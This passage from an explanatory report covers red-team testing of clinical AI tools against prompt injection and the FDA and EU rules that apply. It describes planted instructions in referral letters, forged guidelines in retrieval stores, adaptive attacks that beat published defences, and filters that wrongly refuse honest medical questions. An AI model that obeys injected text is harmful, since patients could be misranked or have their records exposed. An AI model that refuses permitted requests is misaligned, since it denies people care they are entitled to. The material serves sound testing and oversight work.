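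Testers can also assume that the model will obey an injected instruction and check what it could then do. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, covers prompt injection in its 2025 list of risks. That entry, *OWASP LLM01*, recommends regular attack simulations that treat the model as an untrusted user and test whether the access controls around it work. For the referral assistant, testers would assume that instructions in a letter already controlled the model, then see whether it could open another patient's record.

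### Choosing the attacks

Most testers start with existing attacks. Vassilev and colleagues list several public collections of these, including one for hijacked agents, and two open-source programs for finding weaknesses, Garak and PyRIT. Public collections are quick to run and let testers try the same attacks on two products. However, the listed collections are not specific to medicine, and a developer may already have trained its model to resist them.

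Shared lists of attack types help testers notice what a collection leaves out. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives each type a code, such as NISTAML.018 for prompt injection by the user and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. Two laboratories can use the codes to check that they tested the same type of attack. The index lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, so the code alone does not identify the attacker's goal, and a useful test report gives both. Testers should look for corrections before copying the codes, because there is a June 2025 notice on the taxonomy's web page of an error on the page where the index begins.

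OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) instead ranks risks and supplies attack scenarios, mitigations and a mapping to NIST's and other frameworks. The top three risks are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the other seven, which are improper output handling, misinformation, supply chain weaknesses, poisoned data or models, uncontrolled use of computing resources, exposure of hidden context, and flaws in the vectors and embeddings (numerical codes for text) used in document search. Several of these concern the software around the model. With improper output handling, for example, the booking system could act on what the referral assistant writes without checking it.

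OWASP's 2026 ranking combines practitioners' votes with records of actual incidents. The security company ReversingLabs reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year running, mostly because of expert judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that incident counts alone would have left it outside the top ten. OWASP says few clean cases reach public databases because companies work hard to stop injection. That may be right, but the counts would also be low if victims seldom noticed injections or attackers seldom attempted them.

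A clinical tester also has reason to move misinformation up from seventh place on the list. Infosecurity Magazine notes that it is among the most common risks in the incident records, and in a tool that gives medical advice, a believable wrong answer may well be the main way patients are harmed. Neither list includes a pass mark, and Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk to tolerate because that depends on the use.

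### Should the attacks resemble ordinary care?

Some clinicians object that researchers put too much effort into attacks that would never come up in a consultation. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review published in May 2026, makes this case. Its reviewers screened 5,331 articles and found 33 that tested the robustness of language models in medicine. They judged that only 11 of the 33 used scenarios resembling real clinical interactions, while 3 were mixed and 19 were implausible.

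The reviewers counted a test as plausible if a practising clinician might give a model the same question or task in routine work, even with incomplete or wrong information. Of the 19 studies with implausible tests, 15 used what the reviewers call intentional misrepresentation, such as hidden instructions in an image or a request to defend an answer known to be wrong. Three used inputs that no clinic would produce, such as text with key words replaced by a blank marker, and one swapped a basic attribute of the patient. Nearly all 33 studies tested single prompts, whereas a real diagnosis develops as new information arrives. The reviewers conclude that the existing evidence cannot support decisions about deploying such tools for clinical decision support.

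*Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* argues that robustness in medicine has to cover ordinary prompts, because a change in wording, order, tone or urgency may alter a recommendation even when the clinical facts are the same. For example, it would be a safety problem, even without an attacker, if the referral assistant ranked a patient lower because the family doctor writes tersely.

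A test limited to what honest doctors would type can't measure a model's resistance to an attack, however realistic its cases are. Clinicians are surely unlikely to undermine a model deliberately, as the review argues, but the person who alters a referral letter may not be a clinician. The review accepts that attack tests matter for finding worst-case failures, and recommends using them alongside tests built from realistic cases.

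The review's classification also depends heavily on intent. The reviewers classed Omar and colleagues' study of invented laboratory tests as implausible, although an honest mistake could produce much the same text. They acknowledge that such judgements are partly subjective. Because they excluded tools that only summarise, the 33% figure does not cover research on ambient scribes.

The criticism does establish that an attack should look as if it belongs in a medical record, as the forged expert consensus used by Sakib and colleagues did. Clinicians are well placed to write such attacks. In the review, 8 of the 19 studies with relevant experts used plausible scenarios, compared with 3 of the other 14. This suggests that involving experts helps but isn't enough, though the numbers are small.

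### Defining success and severity

Testers should define success before they run the attacks, so that they aren't tempted to adjust the definition after seeing the answers. Even then, one set of results can yield several success rates. Suppose the referral assistant processes 100 letters and ranks 60 correctly without an attack. For 5 of the other 40, it already gives the ranking the attacker wants. With hostile text added, it gives the attacker's ranking for 30 of the 60 it had right and 10 of the 40 it had wrong. The success rate is then 50% of the letters it originally ranked correctly, or 40% of all letters, or an increase of 35 percentage points over the unattacked result. All three are legitimate, but readers need to know which one a report uses. The last two differ because 5 letters received the attacker's ranking without any attack, which is why every attack needs a matching control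 run without the hostile text.

The success rate also depends on whether testers count attempts or scenarios. If they try each of 12 scenarios ten times and succeed once in each, the rate is 10% by attempt and 100% by scenario. A developer might prefer to publish the 10% figure, but the 100% figure would matter more to an attacker who can keep trying.

A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm the successful attacks cause. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks on one product succeed, each causing it to exaggerate the benefits of a harmless supplement. On a second product, only 5 of 100 succeed, but each removes a penicillin allergy from a summary. The second product is clearly more dangerous, even though attacks on it succeed a quarter as often.

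Testers can report harm at more than one severity cut-off, as Lee and colleagues do. The share of harmful answers can rise at one cut-off and fall at another. When Lee and colleagues cleaned the retrieved documents for one small medical model, moderate-or-worse harm rose from 64.1% to 65.6% while severe harm fell from 21.9% to 18.8%. With 64 cases, those changes amount to one answer and two answers, too few to judge the defence, but they show that one measure can't replace the other. Severity also depends on the product. A wrong dose in a draft that a pharmacist will check is less dangerous than the same dose in an order that goes through unchecked.

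### Who grades the answers

The cheapest grader is a keyword search, which might count any answer that mentions thalidomide as a failure, even one that warns the patient never to take it. Physicians would not make that mistake, but they are expensive, and a large test can produce thousands of answers. Many testers therefore use a second language model to grade the answers.

Suppose a grader catches 75% of truly harmful answers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 97% of harmless ones (its specificity). If the true rate of harm is p, the rate it reports will be:

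reported rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

This grader overstates the failure rate of a fairly safe tool and understates that of a dangerous one. If the true rate is 1%, it reports 3.7%, and most of the failures it flags are false alarms. If the true rate is 40%, it reports 31.8%.

A grader that performs well in a trial may do worse in the full test. The grader Lee and colleagues chose gave readable replies for all 150 cases in the selection trial, but for only 72.8% of the 8,515 attack answers it later scored.

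Attacks can also fool an automated grader because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, it is itself a machine-learning model and can be manipulated in the same ways. A program that searches for attacks by trying to raise its score may find text that misleads the grader while the tested model's behaviour stays harmless. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. Vassilev and colleagues warn that models that screen for harmful content may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. For the same reason, a grader closely related to the tested model could miss real failures.

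Physicians can check the automated grader by grading a random sample of answers without knowing which ones followed an attack. The sample has to include answers that the grader passed, because reviewing only flagged answers would not reveal the harm it missed.

### Counting refusals of honest requests

A tool that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Any test of a defence must therefore include honest requests and measure the false refusal rate, which is the number of honest requests refused divided by the number made. The honest requests should include difficult cases, such as a question about the lethal dose of paracetamol. That question may come from a worried parent, and a filter that blocks it could delay treatment.

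Because attacks are probably rare, even a small false refusal rate can outweigh the benefit of a filter. Suppose one message in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter blocks 90% of hostile messages and 2% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it would block 9 of the 10 attacks and about 2,000 honest requests. Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on what the attacks could do and what happens to the people refused. A hospital might accept this many false refusals for software that can change prescriptions, provided a person promptly handles each blocked request.

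Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring such properties together and plotting defences on a graph with one axis for each property. If one defence is better on both axes, the choice is easy. More often, one resists attacks better and the other answers more legitimate questions, so the choice depends on which matters more in a particular clinic, and the graph doesn't show that.

### From a count to a probability

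The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts, n. If no attempt succeeds, the measured rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%. This bound is very close to 3/n for all but small tests.

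If 300 attacks on the referral assistant all fail, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. The test cannot rule out a success rate of one in a hundred. Someone who makes k independent tries succeeds at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 tries has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The test doesn't rule out this worst case, but the true rate could be far lower. To keep the attacker's chance over 100 tries below 1%, the success rate per try would have to be about 0.01%, and demonstrating that would take around 30,000 attacks without a success.

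In practice, attempts are rarely independent, because test sets often contain many versions of a few ideas. If the 300 attacks were 30 ideas with ten wordings each, and the wordings of an idea nearly always succeeded or failed together, the test would provide about as much information as 30 independent attempts. The upper bound would then be about 10% rather than 1%.

Repeating an attack raises a similar problem, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and an attack that fails once may work the next time. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80% in agent tests discussed in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would reach 82% after two tries and 99% after five. But some tasks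 are vulnerable to almost any attack and others resist every attempt, so simply repeating an attack tends to raise the rate less than this calculation predicts, while someone who learns from each failure can raise it far more.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list measures resistance to attacks that people wrote before they saw the defence. Real attackers can study a refusal, change their approach and try again, so the probability of success does not stay at p. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks that adapted to each defence. Most of the defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

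Two defences that added wording to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks beat them more than 95% of the time. For a model trained specifically to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks also got past three of the four filters that screen text for signs of an attack more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. Another defence relied on a check hidden from the attacker. Secrecy helped only a little, since adaptive attacks beat this defence 76% of the time without knowledge of the check and 95% of the time with it.

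The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected group of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the humans because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. Still, a test that relied on the automated search alone would have missed weaknesses that people could find. NIST also regards red-teaming competitions as a way to learn how well defences withstand attackers who keep changing their methods.

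These results show that a low score on a fixed list of attacks does not imply a low risk from a determined person. They do not mean that 90% of attacks on a clinical tool would succeed, because none of the tests was medical and the researchers deliberately devoted large resources to finding out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A patient who tries for an evening is a weaker attacker, and Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

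A better way to test a clinical tool is to tell skilled testers how its defences work, let them revise each failed attack, and record how many tries and hours they needed. A report that testers caused the first severe failure within 20 minutes, or caused none in 200 hours, would be more useful to a hospital than a single percentage. Even 200 hours without a severe failure wouldn't prove the tool safe, since someone with more time or a new idea might succeed.

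### Retesting after each change

A test result applies to one version of a product at one time. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the result may no longer hold once someone invents a new attack, the developer trains the model further or the model's capabilities improve. They recommend continued evaluation after release. In a clinical tool, a new system prompt, filter or guideline store can matter as much as a new model. Testers should record the version of every part, including any model rented from another company, which may replace it on its own schedule.

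Old attacks are worth keeping because a fixed flaw can return. But if the developer has seen them, a perfect score may show only that the product now resists those particular attacks. A retest therefore also needs new attacks, preferably from people who did not work on the fix, and new legitimate requests to check whether the fix has made the product refuse too often.

Luck can also look like improvement in a small retest. The most reliable way to compare the old and new versions is to run the same attacks on both and count the cases whose result changed. Lee and colleagues saw severely harmful answers drop from five to one with a stronger system prompt, so at best four cases improved and none got worse. If the stronger prompt had no real effect and each of those four results was equally likely to move either way, all four would still move in the same direction one time in eight.

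## What the US Food and Drug Administration expects

The FDA can keep a medical device off the US market if its maker has not dealt with cybersecurity. Since 2023, federal law has also required makers of internet-capable devices to submit security information when they apply to sell them. Both apply only to products that are legally devices, which leaves out many clinical tools. For devices, the FDA recommends several kinds of security test but has not set a minimum level of resistance to prompt injection.

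### Which clinical tools are devices

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the FDA's current guidance on the exemption, gives the four conditions in the statute. The software must meet all of them:

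1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or sensor, or a pattern in such signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the software.

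The conditions are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is only guidance, which the agency revised twice in January 2026. The FDA still holds that software giving a doctor one specific answer fails the third condition, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington describes this as a softer stance within the same approach. Such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could resume enforcement.

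The FDA's examples show how a small change can bring a product back under active oversight:

| What the software does for a doctor | Change that makes the FDA's oversight apply |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | It predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an approved antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use | It also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
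| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | It analyses the scan itself, or uses information that nobody can trace to accepted sources |

None of these examples depends on how easily someone could manipulate the software. A product that reads scans for a medical purpose is a device, so the risk of hidden text in a scan falls under FDA oversight. A product that answers doctors' questions from written guidelines may be exempt, even though a forged guideline could mislead it just as badly. The fourth condition relies on the doctor to catch errors, but a doctor who checks an answer against a convincing forged guideline could miss them. The last row of the table offers some protection, since it may be hard to show that a tool's sources are sound if it searches the open web.

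Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA's commissioner presented the first January revision, and another on wellness products, as promoting AI innovation. The agency issued both documents without asking for public comment. Neither specifically mentions AI, so makers of language-model products have to apply general rules to their own case.

An ambient scribe that only drafts a note makes no recommendation and most likely falls under the separate exclusions for administrative software and patient records. The FDA classifies a product function by function, so if the scribe also suggests a diagnosis or a drug, that function has to meet the four conditions. A scribe that analysed the sound of a patient's voice for signs of disease would probably fail the first condition.

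Chatbots for patients can't use the decision support exemption, which covers only software for professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. Whether a chatbot is a device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A chatbot sold to diagnose symptoms is probably a device unless another FDA policy exempts it, but a general chatbot that its maker does not offer for diagnosis or treatment probably isn't, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

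The hypothetical referral assistant may be exempt if it shows a specialist the letter, a suggested ranking and the reasons, and the specialist decides. The exemption does not apply if the ranking goes straight to the booking software, because no professional reviews it. Suppose the maker sells the second version and accepts that it is a device.

### What section 524B requires

Most device makers that need the FDA's permission use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An AI product can qualify by comparison with older software that has no AI, but only if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A reviewer could reasonably decide that prompt injection raises such a question, since a conventional triage program doesn't follow instructions written into its input. The maker might then need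 the De Novo route for new types of device, or premarket approval if the risk is high.

Section 524B of the Act applies to all of these routes. Congress passed it in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It covers any "cyber device", meaning a device that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), even a USB port counts as an ability to connect, whether or not the maker intended that use. A referral assistant that sends letters to a language model on another company's servers qualifies.

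The maker of a cyber device has three main legal duties:

1. **Plan for flaws found after release.** The maker must submit a plan to monitor, identify and address them in a reasonable time. The plan must include coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which people report a flaw privately to the maker and allow time for a fix before publication.
2. **Keep the device secure.** The maker must have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and must make updates and patches available.
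3. **List the software.** The maker must supply a software bill of materials, an inventory of the product's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

These duties apply only when the maker submits an application. In practice, section 524B does not apply to software that needs no application, including decision support software for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules. The FDA's recommendations still cover devices that need no application, but makers are not required to follow them.

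The FDA recommends that the maker use the disclosure plan to name the people responsible, state how often it will look for new flaws and test the product, and explain how it will tell customers about a fix. The plan should cover flaws reported by outside researchers and suppliers as well as those the maker finds. Reviewers see the plan before the product goes on sale, so they can ask in advance how the maker would handle a report of prompt injection.

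The law requires device makers to patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that they can justify, and to patch as soon as possible any critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risk. The FDA defines uncontrolled risk as an unacceptable remaining risk of patient harm due to inadequate safeguards.

Prompt injection is hard to fit into this scheme because no patch can remove it from today's models. The FDA accepts that no device can be completely secure, so a maker could argue that limits on what the assistant can do keep the remaining risk acceptably low. It is also unclear what would count as a patch, which the FDA describes as a change to the device's code that addresses a cyber risk. A new filter would qualify, but a rewritten system prompt or a retrained model might not.

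The software inventory has a similar limitation. The FDA recommends that it include each component's level of supplier support and the date that support will end. A hospital could use the inventory to find every product that uses a withdrawn model, but not to judge how readily that model follows instructions in a referral letter.

### What the FDA recommends that makers submit

The FDA reissued its cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026. NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) reports that the new version added no technical security requirements. It mainly aligned the text with a regulation that had taken effect the day before and made ISO 13485, an international quality standard, part of US device law. That regulation requires device makers to manage risk and validate their software. The guidance describes one way to meet these requirements for security, and makers may use another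 if it satisfies the law.

The first document the FDA recommends is a threat model. It should cover the whole system around the device, including suppliers, update servers and the hospital's network. The FDA suggests assuming that an attacker already controls that network and can alter or replay messages on it. An equally cautious assumption for the referral assistant would be that the author of any letter might be hostile.

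The maker then assesses each risk. The FDA recommends judging how easily someone could exploit a weakness and how badly patients could be hurt. In ordinary safety work, a company might use past records to estimate how often a part will fail, but the FDA considers that approach unsuitable for cyberattacks because past records and models cannot give the likelihood of an incident. Under the FDA's approach, a maker can't dismiss prompt injection just because it knows of no attacks, which matters because nobody has good figures on how often people attack clinical tools.

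The FDA also asks for diagrams and explanations of the system, which it calls architecture views. One of these views shows how a single compromise could harm many patients. For the referral assistant, that view should include the store of guidelines the assistant consults, because one forged document there could affect every referral on the same subject, while a hostile letter might affect only one referral.

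Next come the tests. The FDA names four types, and the right-hand column applies them to the assistant:

| Type of test | What the maker should show | Possible test of the referral assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | Each security feature in the design exists and works | Check that the assistant can open only the record of the patient named in the letter |
| Threat mitigation | Each safeguard reduces the threat that it addresses | Send letters with planted instructions and check whether the safeguards stop them |
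| Vulnerability testing | The product copes with misuse, malformed or unexpected input, known weaknesses and combinations of small flaws | Send damaged files, blank letters and extremely long ones |
| Penetration testing | Skilled testers have tried to find and exploit weaknesses | Let testers revise a letter until an urgent referral comes out as routine |

A penetration test report should describe the testers' expertise and independence, and the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. These details would let a reviewer judge how thorough and independent the test was. If an outside company did the work, the maker should submit the original report. The maker should also explain any decision not to fix a weakness or to fix it later. The FDA does not specifically ask for the number of attempted attacks or the share that succeeded, although a maker could include both.

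A maker could complete all four types of testing without trying prompt injection. The guidance mentions AI only once, to confirm that its security objectives can apply to devices containing AI, and does not name prompt injection. Much of its detailed advice concerns passwords, encryption and software updates. The FDA also recommends checking that incoming data is unaltered, in the expected format and within safe numerical limits. A referral letter containing a deliberately misleading sentence could pass all these checks if it arrived unaltered from a real clinic. The FDA warns that cryptographic checks do not establish whether data is valid.

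The other documents include an account of known software defects, security information for users and records of how quickly the maker has patched earlier versions. The amount of detail should rise with the cybersecurity risk. The FDA recommends repeating security tests regularly after release, such as once a year.

The FDA's advice on product changes suits language models less well. It lists algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections unchanged among those unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and it recommends much less documentation for them. But replacing one language model with another could fit that description and still make the product easier to manipulate, since a newer model is not necessarily safer. A careful manufacturer would therefore repeat its prompt-injection tests after replacing the model.

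Makers do not need a new application for some changes if they have agreed a change control plan with the FDA in advance. The Congressional Research Service explains that such a plan can set performance requirements for later versions. A maker could also use one to commit to new attack tests whenever it changes the model, though the FDA's cybersecurity guidance does not ask for this.

### The 2025 draft on AI devices

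The FDA came closer to the problem in January 2025, when it published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance document. Its cybersecurity section gives seven examples of AI risks that an attacker could cause or make worse:

- **Data poisoning:** planting false or altered data.
- **Model inversion or stealing:** working out details of a model, or copying it.
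- **Model evasion:** crafting inputs that cause a wrong classification.
- **Data leakage:** gaining access to sensitive data used by the model.
- **Overfitting:** making a model fit its data too closely, so that it copes badly with altered patient data.
- **Model bias:** introducing or worsening bias, for instance through the training data.
- **Performance drift:** shifting the data so that the model becomes less accurate.

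Prompt injection is not on the FDA's list. The closest entry is model evasion, since a hostile letter is an input crafted to produce the wrong result. But the FDA describes evasion in terms of classification, which fits a program that labels scans better than it fits one that follows written instructions. A forged guideline could count as data poisoning under the FDA's broad description, and a letter that makes the assistant reveal another patient's record could count as data leakage. The FDA says the list is incomplete, so a reviewer could still ask about prompt injection, but a manufacturer that used the list as a checklist might not think to test for it.

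The FDA recommends at least penetration testing and fuzz testing for these risks. In fuzz testing, a program feeds the product large amounts of malformed or unexpected input and checks for failures. A standard fuzz test is good at finding files that crash software, but it would probably miss prompt injection, because the injected text can be fluent and medically plausible rather than malformed. Penetration testers could find prompt injection if the maker included it in their scope.

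The FDA suggests countering evasion by checking inputs strictly and training the model on examples of attacks. It warns that such training can make the model less accurate and asks makers to explain how they handled the trade-off. Makers also need to test the trained model with attacks that adapt to the defence, because such attacks defeated this kind of training in experiments by Nasr and colleagues.

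The draft has no legal force, and each page is marked "Not for Implementation". The FDA does not appear to have finalised it. Michelle Tarver, director of the agency's device centre, said the centre planned to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. An FDA agenda puts the final version of this draft on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels.

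### AAMI CR515 and reviewers' questions

Makers can also consult a report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards organisation. AAMI CR515:2025 covers security problems specific to devices that use machine learning. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes it as a supplement to AAMI's standard on managing security risks. The report adds advice on building a threat model, judging the effect on patients and choosing safeguards for each stage of a model's life.

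The report identifies 15 types of threat. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, gives five examples: poisoned data or models, inputs crafted to cause misclassification, attacks that extract training data, tampering with a model's output, and compromised suppliers or software libraries. Prompt injection is not among the five, although a referral letter containing malicious instructions resembles a crafted input. Compromised suppliers are relevant to clinical tools because many companies that make these tools rent a model from another company.

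The FDA recognises CR515, so a manufacturer can cite it to explain its methods to a reviewer, but using it is voluntary. Following the report would not prove that a product resists attack, since a manufacturer can consider all 15 threats and still choose weak safeguards.

Lawyers at Hogan Lovells say the FDA has asked far more cybersecurity questions about AI devices since it published the draft and recognised CR515. Their examples concern control of data, data poisoning and access to personal information. Some companies were surprised by detailed questions about products with only a USB port, but such questions are consistent with the FDA's broad reading of "ability to connect".

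This is the impression of one law firm that advises device makers, and it gives no count of questions or applications. It is still plausible evidence that reviewers raise the issues in a draft document before it is final. It is weaker evidence about prompt injection, because none of the lawyers' examples involve it.

### How recommendations gain force

The FDA's cybersecurity recommendations are not binding, but a company must still convince the agency that its device is safe and effective, and the FDA considers cybersecurity in that decision. The guidance gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. The FDA might ask for more test data and, if the answer was inadequate, would probably refuse to find the product equivalent to the older product it is compared with, so a 510(k) application would fail. Bloomberg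 Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) therefore advises companies to check their practices against the guidance.

Failing to maintain the security processes or provide the patches that section 524B requires is a prohibited act under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and can lead to enforcement action.

Companies also face a financial risk under the False Claims Act, a federal law that makes them liable for knowingly submitting false claims for government money. The government can recover up to three times its loss plus penalties, and a whistleblower can bring the case and receive a share. In July 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, had agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations about products it sold to federal agencies. The department alleged that the machines' software had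 security weaknesses, that Illumina lacked an adequate security programme, and that it had falsely claimed to meet recognised security standards. It claimed Illumina was liable whether or not a breach had occurred. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

The Illumina case suggests that falsely claiming to follow a voluntary standard can cost a company money, though it did not turn the FDA's recommendations into law and did not involve language models. If the referral assistant's maker told a federal hospital that independent testers had tried prompt injection when they had not, the False Claims Act could apply. It could also apply to a scribe that is not a device, because the Act concerns false claims for federal money.

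### No maximum attack success rate

Section 524B, the 2026 cybersecurity guidance and the cybersecurity section of the 2025 draft set no maximum attack success rate. They also do not specify how many attacks a maker must try, how severe a harmful answer must be to count as a failure, or how many honest requests a safeguard may refuse. The figures the FDA recommends tracking are the share of known vulnerabilities that the maker has patched, how long each patch took, and how long the patch took to reach devices in use.

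The FDA asks the maker to propose its own criteria for acceptable security risk and its own scoring method. This approach is reasonable because a single limit for every product could reward companies that chose easy tests. However, a maker that leaves prompt injection out of its threat model will have no criterion for it, and the gap may go unnoticed unless a reviewer asks.

Hospitals may not see the results of security tests either. In its 2025 draft, the FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the type of model, its limitations, the data used to develop and test it, and plans for updates. The list does not include security test results, so a hospital may have to ask the maker whether anyone tried prompt injection and what happened.

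The FDA may yet write rules specific to generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper covers risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards, according to the FDA's announcement, but sets no requirements. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that commenters gave widely differing advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposal to sort devices by risk on two axes, one for how independently a device acts and one for how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the idea but wants the FDA to refine it.

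The two axes would rightly place software that can change a prescription above software that drafts advice for a doctor to check, but they do not directly measure how easily an outsider can cause the wrong output. Two referral assistants could be equally independent and make equally serious mistakes. If one read only forms completed by hospital staff and the other read letters and attachments from anyone, the second would need much more testing against indirect injection.

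## What regulators in Europe, the UK, Australia and Canada expect

Of these four jurisdictions, only the European Union has a law written for AI that requires resistance to manipulated inputs. Article 15 of its AI Act covers many medical devices, but their makers will not have to comply until August 2028. The UK, Australia and Canada apply general device law to clinical tools and add guidance, most of which discusses security in broad terms. None of the four has set a maximum attack success rate, and neither has the FDA.

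### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their life. It treats accidents and attacks separately.

For accidents, a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it deals with people or other software. For attacks, it must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Makers must also take measures, where appropriate, against a list of weaknesses specific to AI:

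- **Data poisoning:** manipulation of the training data.
- **Model poisoning:** manipulation of pre-trained components used in training.
- **Adversarial examples or model evasion:** "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".
- **Confidentiality attacks.**
- **Model flaws.**

Prompt injection is not on the list, but a referral letter with a planted instruction fits the third item well, since its author wants the hypothetical referral assistant to give the wrong ranking. That item's wording is broader than the FDA's description of evasion, which refers to classification. A forged guideline in a RAG store is harder to categorize. The Act ties data poisoning to training data, and the assistant reads the guideline but isn't trained on it, so the forgery would probably have to count as a misleading input.

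A patient who uses direct injection against a patient chatbot probably still counts as an "unauthorised third party". The chatbot's maker might argue otherwise because patients are allowed to type into it, but that permission doesn't extend to overriding the developer's instructions. The list of weaknesses also applies no matter who wrote the input.

The larger problem is the word "appropriate" in Article 15, which leaves a maker to decide how much resistance is enough and defend that decision. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions that they think earlier work largely neglected. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it contains none itself.

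Under the EU AI Act, hospitals should learn more about a system than they would from the public summary described in the FDA's 2025 draft guidance. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, and Article 13 requires them to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the maker tested it. Hospitals could use this information to compare two products only if the makers had run similar tests.

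Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not mention red-teaming. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, but only from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the aim is to find large-scale "systemic" risks. A company that licenses one of those models for a referral assistant would learn little from such tests about how the assistant handles forged referral letters.

### The standards that would supply the tests

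EU laws of this kind usually state a goal and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. A manufacturer that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the part of the law the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting the most relevant standards, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness and prEN 18282 on the cybersecurity of AI systems. Whether a notified body (the outside organisation that assesses a device) asks for prompt-injection results will depend largely on their final wording.

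These standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It also requires the Commission to request standards that would let a maker comply with the AI Act and the relevant product law together. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that standards should make it easier to turn the legal requirements into concrete processes. Until the new standards exist, makers can use parts of device security standards such as IEC 81001-5-1, which covers how to develop and maintain secure health software but was not written with language models in mind.

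Under the Omnibus, an AI system that meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a general EU law on digital products, will count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Medical devices probably cannot use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation.

### When a medical device is high-risk

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Section A of Annex I to the EU AI Act, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The listed laws include the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and its counterpart for laboratory tests, the IVDR.

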